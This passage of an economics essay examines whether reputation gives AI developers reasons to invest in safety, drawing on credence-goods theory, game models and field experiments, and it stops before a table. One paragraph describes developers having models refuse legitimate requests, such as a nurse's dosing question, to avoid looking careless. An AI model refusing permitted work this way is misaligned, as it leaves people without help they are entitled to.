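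Customers learn about the safety of an AI developer's models mostly through bad-news learning, because they see nothing happen when the company tests a model properly and removes a danger. They learn about capability through good-news learning, from successes such as a model solving a problem that no earlier model could. The same company can therefore face both kinds of learning.

The difference matters more when products change quickly. Let ρ be the yearly interest rate, and μ the number of times a year that a good product has a breakthrough or a bad one breaks down. When versions change at least as often as news arrives, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's results imply an upper limit on what a firm will spend. Under good news, it won't invest if c is above

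λ/(ρ + λ) × μ/(ρ + λ).

Under bad news, after some rearranging, the limit is

λ/(ρ + λ) × μ/(ρ + μ).

With an interest rate of 10% and one piece of news every two years (μ = 0.5), both limits are 0.69 if versions also last two years on average. If versions last three months, the good-news limit falls to 0.12 and the bad-news limit rises to 0.81.

A breakthrough proves that the current version is good, which is worth little if that version will soon be gone. Although a breakdown proves only that the current version is bad, its effect can last long after that version has left the market, because customers who see it conclude that the firm won't invest in later versions either.

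So frequent changes needn't destroy a reputation for safety, but this result relies on strong assumptions. Below the bad-news limit, investment is possible but not certain. When versions change quickly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which customers expect no care and the firm takes none. A developer whose customers already assume it cuts corners would gain little by stopping.

The simple bad-news case also assumes that good products never break down, but careful AI developers can have accidents too. When an accident is only weak evidence of carelessness, a firm with a very high reputation again has little to lose from one. In one numerical example, where customers receive a steady stream of noisy information, the firm stops investing once they are more than 90% sure that its product is good. Such investment also disappears once versions change fast enough. The favourable result for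 bad news holds best for failures that a careful developer would almost never have.

A firm can have less reason to invest in quality when customers see its breakthroughs as well as its breakdowns. If breakthroughs are more common than breakdowns, they give a disgraced firm a second chance, so it has less to fear from failing. When versions also change quickly, the firm may stop investing altogether, even though its customers have more information. An AI developer might get such a second chance from an impressive new model, but this would weaken its incentive to be safe only if customers took the model's capability as a sign of safety. The economists' model doesn't cover this, since its products have just one kind of quality.

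### Two effects of faster turnover

Frequent product changes both strengthen and weaken a company's incentive to be careful. They strengthen it because investment soon shows up in a product that customers can buy, but weaken it because a hidden fault is less likely to surface before the company replaces the model.

To measure the first effect, suppose customers could see quality immediately. A good version would earn its premium of 1 a year until the next version arrived, which is worth 1/(ρ + λ) today. The firm invests when λ times this amount exceeds c, so it would spend at most λ/(ρ + λ) per year. To measure the second effect, suppose a fault surfaces at a rate μ, whether or not the version is still current. The chance that the fault surfaces before the firm replaces the version is μ/(μ + λ).

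These illustrative figures again use ρ = 0.1 and μ = 0.5.

| Replacements per year (λ) | Average time as the current model | Weight on investment, λ/(ρ + λ) | Chance that the fault surfaces first, μ/(μ + λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 months | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 2 months | 0.98 | 0.08 |

Faster turnover raises the weight on investment most when turnover is slow to begin with. Shortening a model's time as the newest from ten years to two raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.83. Shortening it from one year to two months adds only 0.07, while the chance of catching the fault in time falls by about three-quarters. Frontier developers already replace their models so quickly that going faster would add little to the weight.

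A fault has longer to surface if we count the whole time a model is on sale. GPT-5's sixteen months on sale correspond to λ = 0.75, which raises the chance to 40%, though many customers may have moved to a newer model by then.

The first effect also depends on safety costing the same per year however many models the company releases. That is roughly true of a permanent test team or of tools that work on every model, but each release adds the cost of computing time for tests and of sales lost to delay. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn note that their model works equally well if the firm pays a cost each time a new version arrives. If quality is visible to buyers, the firm would pay up to 1/(ρ + λ) per version. This is worth 1.67 years of the premium at one replacement every two years, and 0.24 years, or about three months, at four a year. Quick turnover can therefore make it worthwhile to build a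 good safety team but not to delay each release until the team has finished.

### Whether buyers blame the model or the company

If buyers blame only the model, a fault that surfaces after the company has replaced it doesn't count against the new model, and the company loses nothing. Multiplying the two figures in the table gives a rough measure of the incentive to invest, which is 0.42 when models last two years and 0.11 when they last three months. In this case, the worry about constant change is justified.

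If buyers blame the company, releasing a new model doesn't protect it. The fault still takes two years to surface on average, but that delay reduces the expected loss by only a sixth. Multiplying the remaining 0.83 by the weight on investment gives 0.69 for two-year models and 0.81 for three-month models. These match the bad-news limits above, where customers also turned against the firm. In this case, faster turnover slightly strengthens the incentive, at least for safety spending that doesn't rise with the number of releases.

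Buyers may divide the blame for a failure between the company and the model. On these numbers, moving from two-year to three-month models strengthens the incentive to be careful if buyers put more than about 72% of the blame on the company, and weakens it otherwise. The exact figure depends on assumptions that nobody has measured for AI, but a little suspicion of the company probably isn't enough to strengthen the incentive.

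What buyers blame also determines how much the company can lose, which the deterrence condition represents as s, the share of reputational rent that disappears after a discovery. If buyers blame one model, the company may lose only the rent from that model, but if they blame the company, it can lose rent from everything it sells and from models it hasn't built yet.

Economists have studied this as umbrella branding, the practice of selling several products under one name. In *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, Wernerfelt (1988) treated the shared name as a kind of bond, because a firm that gives a new product the name of an established one puts the sales of both at risk. Customers can draw on their experience with either product, so sharing the name costs a firm more if its new product is poor. Under some conditions, this makes the name a credible sign that the new product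 is good.

Cabral (2000), in *Stretching Firm and Brand Reputation*, considered a firm that can launch a new product under its existing name or a new one. The existing name helps to sell the new product, but the new product's performance then affects what people think of the old one. Among firms with the same reputation, those with sufficiently high quality use the existing name and the others use a new one, so customers can learn something about a firm's quality from its choice.

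AI developers use this kind of branding, with family names such as GPT and Claude. Since this is the usual practice, buyers probably learn little about a new release from its family name. But the shared name does make it easier for them to connect one model's failure with the next model. By contrast, Google's "preview" label gives customers useful warning that a model is provisional, but it may also lead them to excuse faults they would otherwise blame on Google.

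A shared name matters only if buyers think the products have something in common. Suppose they think a company has an 80% chance of being careful, and that a careful company's models are unsafe 10% of the time and a careless company's 50% of the time. They would put the chance that its next model is unsafe at 18%. If they learn that one of its models was unsafe, they should raise this to 32%. If they thought instead that every model had an independent 18% chance of being unsafe, regardless of who made it, they would learn nothing about the next model from the failure.

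Under the first set of beliefs, frequent releases can help buyers learn. If buyers saw six models in a row turn out to be safe, they would be more than 99% sure that the company was careful. The evidence would be much weaker if nobody had time to examine the models properly. Buyers who did become 99% sure would be slow to react to a later failure, as in the model of Cripps and his co-authors.

A company with a bad record may also try to drop its name. In *Reputation-Driven Industry Dynamics* (Vial and Zurita 2013), firms with poor records leave the market and some return under a new name. This would be difficult for a well-known frontier developer, which would lose its customers' trust in all its other products and would probably still be recognized. Dropping a single model's name is much easier. If buyers blame the model rather than the company, the company can get most of the benefit of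 a fresh start by releasing a successor.

### What carries over between models

How much buyers should blame the company depends on why the model failed. If a developer skipped a test because it had promised a launch date, the same managers may do it again under the next deadline, so buyers can infer a lot about the next model from the failure. They can infer much less if an engineer loaded the wrong file in one training run, unless the company had no procedure for catching such mistakes.

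A training method can cause the same fault in several models. Suppose a developer rewards its models for answers that users like, and one of them learns to flatter users. A new model trained the same way may well flatter them too, even if it is better at everything else. Changing the method could remove this fault, but it could also introduce new ones. After such a change, a clean record with the old method would be less reassuring than it seems.

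Staff carry over too, but not all of them. People who know how to find dangerous faults can take that knowledge to a competitor, while the company keeps its name and perhaps its written procedures. In Wolitzky's account of Mailath and Samuelson's work on the sale of brand names, new competent firms buy middling reputations and build them up, while some inept firms buy excellent ones and run them down. A frontier developer could run down its good reputation the same way without any sale, if its best safety staff left and customers didn't notice.

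Being able to sell a name can also give owners a reason to protect it. Notes on Tadelis (2001), *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism*, describe a model in which owners can sell a good name when they leave, so older owners have as much reason to work as younger ones. Shareholders in an AI company are in a similar position, because whoever buys their shares pays for the profits that the company's name will bring after the sale. But Tadelis found that more able owners can't outbid less able ones for good names, so a high price doesn't show that the buyer will look after the name.

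Buyers usually have to rely on the developer to tell them what has changed. The developer has reason to emphasize how different a new model is if the last one failed, and that it came from the same team and methods if the last one succeeded. Buyers who understand this will discount either claim unless they can check it, for example by finding out whether the developer added the test that would have caught the earlier fault.

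A developer may not know whether its own product is good. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's original model assumes the firm can see this. One variation in their sequel, *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (2010), drops that assumption, so the firm also has to learn about its quality, partly from its own past investment. This seems closer to the position of a developer whose tests may miss dangers. In this variation, the firm invests because it stands to gain from being more confident in its own product. It stops investing as its reputation falls towards the point where it would leave the market, because it doesn't expect to stay long enough to benefit.

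## Models of harms that buyers cannot see or do not bear

In the models discussed so far, a bad product eventually fails, so customers find out it was bad. An AI developer's customers may never learn that it skipped a safety test. If skipping the test leads to a cyberattack on somebody else, customers may hear about it and still keep buying. Economists have studied hidden quality mostly by looking at mechanics and doctors, and their models show what else is needed when customers can't judge the work.

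### How an expert can cheat

Dulleck and Kerschbamer combined the earlier work on these markets in one model. In the model, a customer has a problem that is either minor or major but can't tell which. An expert can find out by examining it. A cheap treatment cures only minor problems, while an expensive one cures both kinds. Afterwards the customer sees only whether the problem is gone.

The expert can therefore cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means providing the cheap treatment for a major problem, overtreatment means providing the expensive one for a minor problem, and overcharging means providing the cheap one but billing for the expensive one. An AI company would undertreat by testing a model too little, overtreat by selling a large model for a job that a small one could do, and overcharge by billing for the large model while running the small one.

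Suppose treating a minor problem costs the expert 20, treating a major one costs 60, and an examination costs 5. A cure is worth 100 to the customer, and one customer in four has a major problem. If experts are honest and compete on price, the average customer ends up 65 better off.

This result requires only one of two safeguards. The first is liability, which means the expert has to cure the customer. Liability rules out undertreatment, and experts then charge everyone a flat price of 30, so they have no reason to overcharge. The second is verifiability, which means the customer can confirm which treatment the expert provided. Experts then set prices that earn them the same profit on both treatments, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one. The result also assumes that customers are alike and stay with the expert who examined them.

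With neither safeguard, experts give everyone the cheap treatment. Customers expect this, so competition pushes the price down to 20, and those with major problems go uncured. The average customer is now only 50 better off. If more than three-quarters of customers had major problems, visiting an expert wouldn't be worthwhile, and the market would disappear. Similarly, AI buyers who can't tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one have no reason to pay extra for tests that may not have happened.

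### Liability and verifiability for AI

Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubted that real markets meet these conditions as often as their model might suggest. A bad repair can hold for a while, so a mechanic's liability has to last long enough to cover it. But a long warranty also covers breakdowns the mechanic didn't cause and gives the owner less reason to look after the car. AI-written code raises the same difficulty. If intruders break into a company's systems a year after it installed the code, the flaw may have come from the model or from changes the company's own programmers made later.

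Buyers can also find it hard to verify a seller's claims even when the seller provides evidence. People often advise drivers to ask the mechanic for the old part, but this helps only if drivers can recognize the part and tell that it came from their own car. Similarly, a developer can publish a report on its safety tests, but a buyer may not know whether the tests covered the version on sale or could have found the danger.

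When the model has liability without verifiability, it matters that customers stay with one seller. At the flat price of 30, customers with minor problems subsidize the others, so a rival can attract customers with minor problems by treating only those problems at a lower price. A developer that gave every customer the same expensive protections could lose its low-risk customers in a similar way. With verifiability, the market works even if customers can leave. Since many AI customers can leave at short notice, proof of what a developer did may be more useful to them than a promise of compensation.

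If customers differ and the seller has market power, some may get worse service than others. In one version of the model, the seller gives an honest diagnosis to customers who probably have minor problems and sells everyone else the expensive treatment without a proper examination. In another, where customers differ in how much they value a cure, some get too little treatment. An AI developer might likewise check its product carefully for a bank with a large contract and much less carefully for individual subscribers.

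The comparison with mechanics has limits. AI faults can take much longer to show. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also assume that the expert knows exactly what the customer needs, and they leave hidden effort in diagnosis out of their model. A developer finds out how dangerous its AI is by running tests that it is tempted to skip. If it skips them, it can truthfully report finding no danger, like a doctor who finds nothing wrong after not ordering a blood test.

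A mechanic can cheat one customer and treat the next one properly, but a developer usually releases the same model to many people. A few expert buyers who test the model thoroughly can therefore protect the rest, provided they publish what they find.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer also discuss a model by Winand Emons in which a monopolist pays in advance for enough capacity to treat everyone properly. Good treatment then costs nothing extra, so customers who can see the capacity trust the monopolist. If customers can see neither the capacity nor the treatment, nobody trades. A developer could do something similar by hiring safety staff and buying computing time in advance, and letting outsiders confirm it. Full testing would still delay the release, so some temptation to skimp would remain.

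Reputation may help where both safeguards are missing. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) reports a laboratory experiment that tested reputation alongside liability, verifiability and competition. But in some models, experts do worse work because they want a good reputation.

### When looking good leads to bad advice

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) showed that an expert's efforts to look good can destroy all the value of the service. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) explains the argument using the example of a car mechanic. Half of the cars need a new engine and half need a tune-up. Each customer comes only once and, before hiring the mechanic, can see which repairs earlier cars got but not which repairs they needed. There is a small chance that the mechanic is bad and replaces every engine. A good mechanic, like the customer,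 wants the right repair.

Suppose each customer gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. Customers start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. If they expect a good mechanic to be honest, each new engine the mechanic installs doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After seven new engines in a row, they put the chance at 56%, and hiring the mechanic is still worthwhile. After eight, they put it at 72%, which is too high for hiring to be worthwhile. Nobody hires the mechanic again, so the mechanic cannot win back their trust.

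Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and the eighth car needs a new engine too. Replacing the eighth engine would end the business. A tune-up would be wrong for this customer, but it would prove that the mechanic isn't bad, because bad mechanics never do tune-ups. A patient mechanic will therefore do the tune-up.

The eighth customer can foresee this and stays away, because they would get a tune-up whatever the car needed, and it would be wrong half the time. The business therefore ends after seven engine replacements, and the mechanic faces the same temptation with the seventh car. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. A very patient mechanic earns almost nothing, even though an honest one would have had only a 1 in 256 chance of replacing the engines in all of the first eight cars.

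Ely and colleagues found that this can happen when customers are free to stay away and any service worth buying might make a good expert look bad. It can still happen if customers learn how the repairs turned out, unless that information is perfectly accurate. It needn't happen if customers think it likely enough that the expert always does the right thing. Ely and Välimäki also showed that the loss is avoidable if customers have long-run interests too.

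For an AI developer, the closest counterpart to the unneeded tune-up is an unneeded refusal. A nurse may ask a chatbot what dose of a medicine is lethal, or a security engineer may ask how a piece of malware works. A well-designed model might answer both, but in a screenshot its answers could look like they came from a careless company's model. A developer worried about its reputation may therefore have its model refuse.

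AI markets are unlikely to collapse the way the mechanic's business does, because business customers return and can see whether a model does their work, and users complain about pointless refusals. The pressure to refuse is probably strongest when the people judging the developer, such as journalists or politicians, don't need the model's answers themselves.

The deterrence condition also covers a firm that neglects hidden work in favour of visible work, which the mechanic model leaves out because the mechanic does only one job per customer. Suppose a developer can afford either a filter that blocks alarming requests or better protection against theft of the model. Outsiders have a 90% chance of noticing a missing filter and a 5% chance of noticing missing theft protection. If customers would react equally badly to either discovery, the expected damage to the developer's reputation is 18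 times as large when it leaves out the filter. It may well choose the filter even if theft would do far more harm. Public pressure to look safe could then make things worse by drawing money away from protections that outsiders are unlikely to notice.

### When somebody else gets hurt

A customer who sees a harm may still have no selfish reason to punish the firm for it. In California's vehicle emissions tests, for example, the driver wants to pass, but other people breathe the exhaust. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of that market, found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Reputation strongly affected these firms' business, but it gave them a reason to be lenient.

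Some AI customers pay for harmful output, like the users of xAI's chatbot Grok who wanted sexual images of real people. Many more are indifferent to harm done to others. For example, a company that uses a model to write accounting software gains little from a safeguard that stops other customers from writing malware, and it loses a little whenever the safeguard blocks its work by mistake.

A harmful feature can therefore be profitable. The developer in the earlier example has a quarterly rent of 100 and a δ of 0.95. If the feature earns it an extra 2 a quarter indefinitely, that income is worth 40 today. If people learn about the harm after a year, customers who account for 3% of the rent leave for good, which costs the developer about 49 in today's money. Removing the feature is then more profitable only if the chance of discovery is at least 82%. If the customers who would leave account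 for only 2% of the rent, keeping the feature is profitable even when discovery is certain.

Buyers may care about harm to outsiders on moral grounds or because they sell to the people who might get hurt. They may also take such harm as evidence that the company will be careless with them too. That inference is reasonable if the harm came from a rushed release, but less so if the company chose weak safeguards against users writing malware, because its model may still write excellent code for everyone else.

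### When the harm is bigger than the company

A company can't lose more than it is worth, which is 2,000 for the developer in the example if all its value comes from trust. Suppose extra testing would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The table assumes that the company loses as much as the disaster costs everyone else, up to the company's whole value.

| Harm done by the disaster | Value of the extra testing to society | Most the company would pay for it |
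|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 20 |

Steven Shavell analysed the same limit for court damages in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An injurer that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to be careful, because harm beyond its assets costs it nothing more. Fines and damages come out of the same 2,000 as losses from lost trust, so adding liability can bring the company's loss closer to that limit but can't raise it.

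If all of Anthropic's quarterly margin of about $6.9 billion depended on trust and stayed constant, the limit would be about $138 billion at a δ of 0.95 and $35 billion at 0.8. Rapid growth would raise both figures. But with a limit of $138 billion, a disaster costing a trillion dollars would deter the company no more than one costing $138 billion. A developer that expects to fall behind has a lower δ, so it has less to lose from a disaster of any size.

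Rare disasters also give customers little to learn from. Suppose a careful company has a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and a careless company has a 1% chance. After five years without a disaster, a customer who started out thinking the company was equally likely to be careful or careless would be only 51% sure that it was careful.

Customers could deter a company more effectively by punishing it for skipping tests, without waiting for a disaster. If there were a 50% chance that somebody would soon discover the skipped tests, and the company then lost a tenth of its value, the expected loss would be 100, five times the most it would pay in the table. But customers would have to leave over a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

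### Models of AI users and developers

Three recent models examine who might discover unsafe AI and how developers would respond. In Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), *Trust or Check?*, users can check the products themselves. In Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, they can rely on a regulator's record, and in Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), *Media and responsible AI governance*, on recommendations from the media. The three papers share many authors and assumptions. All three use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better, so profitable behaviour spreads.

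In the main examples, a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it 0.5. The user gains 4 from a safe product. An unsafe one is worth less and may do the user more harm than good. The table shows a developer's average earnings per round, calculated from the models' payoffs.

| Model | How users decide | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
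| Bashir and colleagues, penalty of 0.1 | Always adopt | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| | Check every time, for ten rounds | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Buscemi and colleagues, penalty of 1.5 | Follow the record of a strict regulator | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| | Follow the record of a lenient regulator | −0.5 | 0 |
| Balabanova and colleagues, no enforcement | Follow commentators who investigate | 3.5 | 0 |
| | Follow commentators who guess | 1.5 | 2 |

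The model by Bashir and colleagues has five types of user. Some always adopt, and others never do. A third type checks every product and stops adopting after an unsafe one. A fourth checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row, which is how the researchers define trust. The fifth stops adopting after three unsafe rounds but still checks occasionally.

On the figures in the table, safe products become more profitable for developers than unsafe ones once about 11% of users check every time, even if all the others adopt without checking. But once developers are safe, the users who check are paying for checks that find nothing. They do worse than users who don't check, so checking dies out and unsafe products become profitable again. Everyone will keep using safe products without checking only if the penalty for an unsafe product is larger than the cost of safety. In the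 model, an institution such as a regulator imposes this penalty, so customers can't keep the market in that state by themselves.

The cost of checking determines how far users can make up for a weak penalty. In simulations with a penalty of 0.1, developers soon became safe when checking cost very little. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, a quarter of what a safe product is worth to the user, developers became unsafe and most users stopped using AI. Safety persisted at higher checking costs when users learned by trial and error, because they sometimes chose at random and so a few kept checking.

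If even an unsafe product leaves its users better off, users who adopt it blindly do best, and only the penalty can make developers act safely. This may usually be the case when outsiders bear the harm.

A check in this model always reveals whether a product is safe, so safety is much easier to judge here than for a credence good. If each check had only a 5% chance of exposing an unsafe product, an unsafe developer would keep a checking user for about eight of the ten rounds. The share of users who must check to stop unsafe products from being more profitable would rise from 11% to 52%. With a 1% chance, unsafe products would be more profitable even if every user checked.

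In Buscemi and colleagues' model, users can't see what developers do. When regulators' records are public, users adopt AI only if the regulator has a record of enforcing the rules. A strict regulator catches every unsafe developer and imposes a penalty of 1.5, which is more than safety costs, so developers do better by being safe. Under a lenient regulator, even a careful developer sells nothing, because it has no way to earn a reputation of its own.

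The outcome depends on the cost of enforcement. The regulator gains 4 when users adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales. If developers are safe and enforcement costs 0.5, a strict regulator earns 3.5 and a lenient one earns nothing, because users stay away. If enforcement costs 5, the strict regulator loses 1 and would do better to be lenient. If users trusted the regulator regardless of its record, it would have no reason to be strict, even when enforcement was cheap.

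The researchers then had AI models play the three roles. In single-round games, making trust depend on the regulator's record led to more trust and safer development among players run by GPT-4o, but to little trust among players run by Mistral Large. Because the results differed between the two models, neither is much of a guide to how people would behave.

**Users who follow the media.** Balabanova and colleagues added commentators, who can either pay to investigate or make a recommendation without investigating. Investigations are always accurate, so an unsafe developer sells nothing and safety is profitable even without a regulator. If the commentators investigate regulators instead of developers, safety again depends on enforcement.

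Whether commentators investigate depends mainly on what it costs them. They gain b in reputation from a correct recommendation and lose w from a wrong one. If all users follow their advice and a guess is wrong with probability p, investigating at a cost of k pays when

p(b + w) > k.

In the main example, p is 0.5 and w is 1. An investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for any positive b, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if b is more than 9. Testing a frontier model for rare dangers is presumably closer to the expensive case, and even a thorough investigation might miss those dangers.

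The model also assumes that the chance of a wrong guess doesn't depend on how many developers are safe. But if nearly all developers were safe, a commentator could recommend every product without investigating and nearly always be right. Commentators would then stop investigating for the same reason that users stop checking in the model by Bashir and colleagues.

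## Experiments with sellers who know more than their customers

In the credence goods model, either liability or verifiability is enough to keep experts honest. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 936 undergraduates, and also gave some sellers a chance to build a reputation.

The students played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. The set-up followed the model. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a major problem. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. A cure was worth 10 points to the buyer, and anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points. Four points were worth a euro, and the average student earned 14 euros.

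The researchers switched four conditions on or off, which made 16 versions of the market. Liability required the seller to fix the problem, and verifiability ruled out overcharging. In the reputation versions, buyers could recognize sellers they had met before but didn't learn how those sellers had treated anyone else. In the competition versions, buyers chose among the four sellers instead of meeting one at random.

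In the table, "undertreated" is the share of treated buyers with major problems who got the cheap treatment. "Gains" is the share of the possible benefit from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

| Sellers | No safeguard: undertreated | No safeguard: gains | Verifiability: undertreated | Verifiability: gains | Liability: gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned, anonymous | 53% | 18% | 60% | 16% | 84% |
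| Assigned, recognizable | 56% | 27% | 38% | 30% | 72% |
| Chosen, anonymous | 73% | 13% | 53% | 34% | 92% |
| Chosen, recognizable | 64% | 14% | 36% | 46% | 96% |

Liability had by far the largest effect, and adding verifiability to it changed little. But the liability in this experiment was stronger than any court could impose, because the rules made undertreatment impossible. Sellers could still overcharge, and when they were assigned to buyers and anonymous, they did so in 75% of the cases where they could. Buyers kept trading because the price differences were small.

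The chance to build a reputation did much less. Without safeguards, it raised trade from 45% to 63% of possible deals, but sellers undertreated about as often as before. Sellers earned more, while buyers averaged 0.75 points a round, less than half what they would have got by not trading. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that buyers may have become too trusting.

### Why reputation did so little in the laboratory

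Theory predicted this result because everyone knew the game would end after round 16. Klein and Leffler's argument about a known last sale therefore applied from the first round.

In any case, sellers had little to lose by undertreating a customer. A seller who treated everyone correctly and charged them all 8, the most common price for the expensive treatment, would earn an average of 4 points per customer, 2.4 more than by not trading. Undertreating one customer saved 4 points. A given buyer and seller met about once every four rounds, so with six rounds left, a seller who drove a buyer away for good could expect to lose only 3.6 points.

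Buyers also had trouble telling what kind of seller they had met. Half of them had minor problems, which the cheap treatment cured, so they couldn't tell whether the seller gave it to everybody. Without verifiability, they couldn't detect overcharging. Huck, Lünser and Tyran had earlier found large effects of reputation in experiments that match the special case where every buyer has a major problem. Buyers in those experiments always discovered cheating, which Dulleck and colleagues suggest may be why reputation had a larger effect there.

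Reputation seemed to help more when buyers could verify the treatment. Undertreatment fell from 60% to 38%, although the direct comparison between those two versions wasn't statistically significant. When buyers could also choose their seller, the market achieved 46% of the possible gains, the highest share in any version without liability.

Verifiability alone failed, contrary to the theory. It should work if sellers earn the same profit on both treatments, but they set such prices only about 4% of the time. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which gave sellers profits of 4 and 2. AI could have a similar problem if well-tested and poorly tested models sell for the same price. Proof of how a developer tested its model would then help only if buyers would pay more for the better-tested one.

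Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it didn't make sellers more honest. Without safeguards or reputation, undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) report this rise as statistically significant in *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*, but the original paper doesn't. Their survey also describes an experiment with 320 subjects by Mimra and colleagues, in which undertreatment and overcharging were more common when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed.

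Students may not behave like professionals, so another experiment in the survey put 96 car mechanics in the role of sellers. Again, liability improved the results and verifiability made no noticeable difference. The mechanics sold more unnecessary treatment than students did, but the gap shrank as the game went on.

### Undercover customers

Drivers usually can't tell which repairs their car needed, but a researcher who has tampered with it can. The economist Henry Schneider loosened the battery cable of a used Subaru, drained some of its coolant, and took it to garages. He told the mechanics that it sometimes didn't start and asked for a thorough inspection.

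*Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), a post on an economics blog, gives the results for 40 garages. Thirteen didn't report the loose cable, even though the complaint pointed to it. Twenty-nine didn't mention the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car plainly didn't need, such as a new starter motor. Missing the low coolant is the failure most like skipping a safety test, because the mechanics may simply not have checked the level.

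Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, also tested whether garages treat customers better when they expect more business. The researchers posed either as one-time customers or as people who might come back, and garages didn't treat the possible repeat customers significantly better. If this comparison used only the 40 visits above, split evenly, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 20 visits in each group and an overall failure rate of about a third, the groups' failure rates would have had to differ by roughly 30 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable.

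Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a larger experiment that they and their colleagues ran in Athens, with 348 undercover taxi rides. Three passengers took the same route at almost the same time. One gave only the destination in Greek, another added in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English.

Drivers took longer detours with both Greek and foreign passengers who said they didn't know the city. But they overcharged foreigners in 23% of rides and Greeks in 6%. Fare rules are the same all over Greece, so a Greek visitor would probably know the fare even without knowing the route. Drivers therefore seem to have cheated mainly on what each passenger couldn't check, although some may have been more willing to cheat foreigners. An AI developer might similarly do thorough work on coding, which customers test every day, and skimp on tests for rare dangers.

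Reputation can't explain why the other 77% of foreigners paid the right fare, because Athens has about 14,000 taxi drivers and a driver was unlikely to see the same passenger again. In the laboratory too, 27% of sellers in the basic market gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds. When a seller with a good reputation behaves well, honesty may be part of the reason.

A German study of 134 garages, also in the survey, found that they charged for repairs they hadn't done 4.5% of the time. This was less common where a garage had more competitors nearby, and more common among garages in financial trouble. The second finding fits the deterrence condition, since a firm that may soon close has less future business to protect. But the study didn't assign financial trouble at random, so badly run garages may have been both poorer and less honest.

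Customers may do better if they share what they know. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023) reports a field experiment on computer repair in which online ratings helped identify sellers who did appropriate work at reasonable prices. The ratings helped most on platforms that filtered out untrustworthy reviews.

### How watermelon sellers gained and lost a reputation

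Reputation can fail to develop even when customers learn a product's quality within hours. Bai (2025), in *Melons as Lemons*, studied fruit stalls in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang, where sellers and customers met repeatedly. Each stall sold all its watermelons in one pile at one price. Of the 300 that Bai tested, 27% were sweet and 30% tasted plain. Sellers could pick out the sweeter ones better than chance, but customers couldn't. Households said they would pay 28% more on average for a premium melon, but no stall had a reputation for selling sweeter ones.

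Bai recruited 60 watermelon sellers in 60 markets, who all agreed to offer a premium pile and a normal pile for two weeks. After that, they could do as they liked. In some markets, researchers used a laser to engrave "premium watermelon" on the melons the seller had chosen for the premium pile. In others, they put the same words on a sticker, and in the rest they added no label. The labels were free for sellers, but customers didn't know this.

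The sellers without labels soon went back to one pile. Most of the others kept separate premium and normal piles, but only those with the laser label made their premium melons sweeter than the market average. Their normal melons stayed about average, and their profits were 30–40% higher than those of sellers without labels. In the sticker group, the premium melons were not significantly better than average and the normal ones were worse. Some of these sellers had put stickers on everything except a few visibly bad melons.

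Half of the sellers could also earn a weekly bonus if their premium melons passed two sweetness checks. The bonus improved quality in both labelled groups. When Bai ended the bonus after six weeks, sellers with the laser label kept up their quality, but quality seemed to fall in the sticker group. A temporary payment can therefore help start a reputation if customers are ready to believe that quality has improved.

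Customers trusted the laser label because it seemed expensive and hard to fake. The laser machine cost about $8,000, whereas anyone could print stickers, which many shoppers had learned to distrust after scandals over forged food certificates. In the laser markets, households that had enjoyed their premium melons were much more likely to buy again, but good experiences had no clear effect in the sticker markets.

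In Bai's model, a label must cost more than a bad seller could earn by using it until customers found out. Suppose the label brings in an extra 1 per period, and money next period is worth 0.95 today. If customers have a 50% chance of catching a bad seller in each period, using the label is worth 1.9 to that seller. If they have a 5% chance, it is worth 10.3, so the label has to cost more than five times as much. A label for AI safety would therefore need to be especially hard to fake, because hidden dangers can take much longer to discover than the poor taste of a melon.

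The labels were no longer available the following season. A year after the experiment, Bai could trace 57 of the sellers, and none still separated better melons from ordinary ones. Profits at these stalls were so small that the machine would have taken about 12 years to pay for itself.

Customers may also have trusted the label more than the stall. All the stalls bought from the same wholesale market, so the engraving could have looked like a supplier's brand. A larger supplier could afford the engraving machine, and the seed company that invented it started using it in several Chinese cities a year after the experiment.

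### Can AI users judge what they get?

Chinese shoppers expected too little from a sticker, but *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) found that AI users can make the opposite mistake and assume that a model will choose much as people do. In January 2025, the researchers asked 300 people in the United States to make nine decisions about matters such as risk and generosity. The subjects then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, although subjects weren't told this.

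The table gives averages for four of the tasks.

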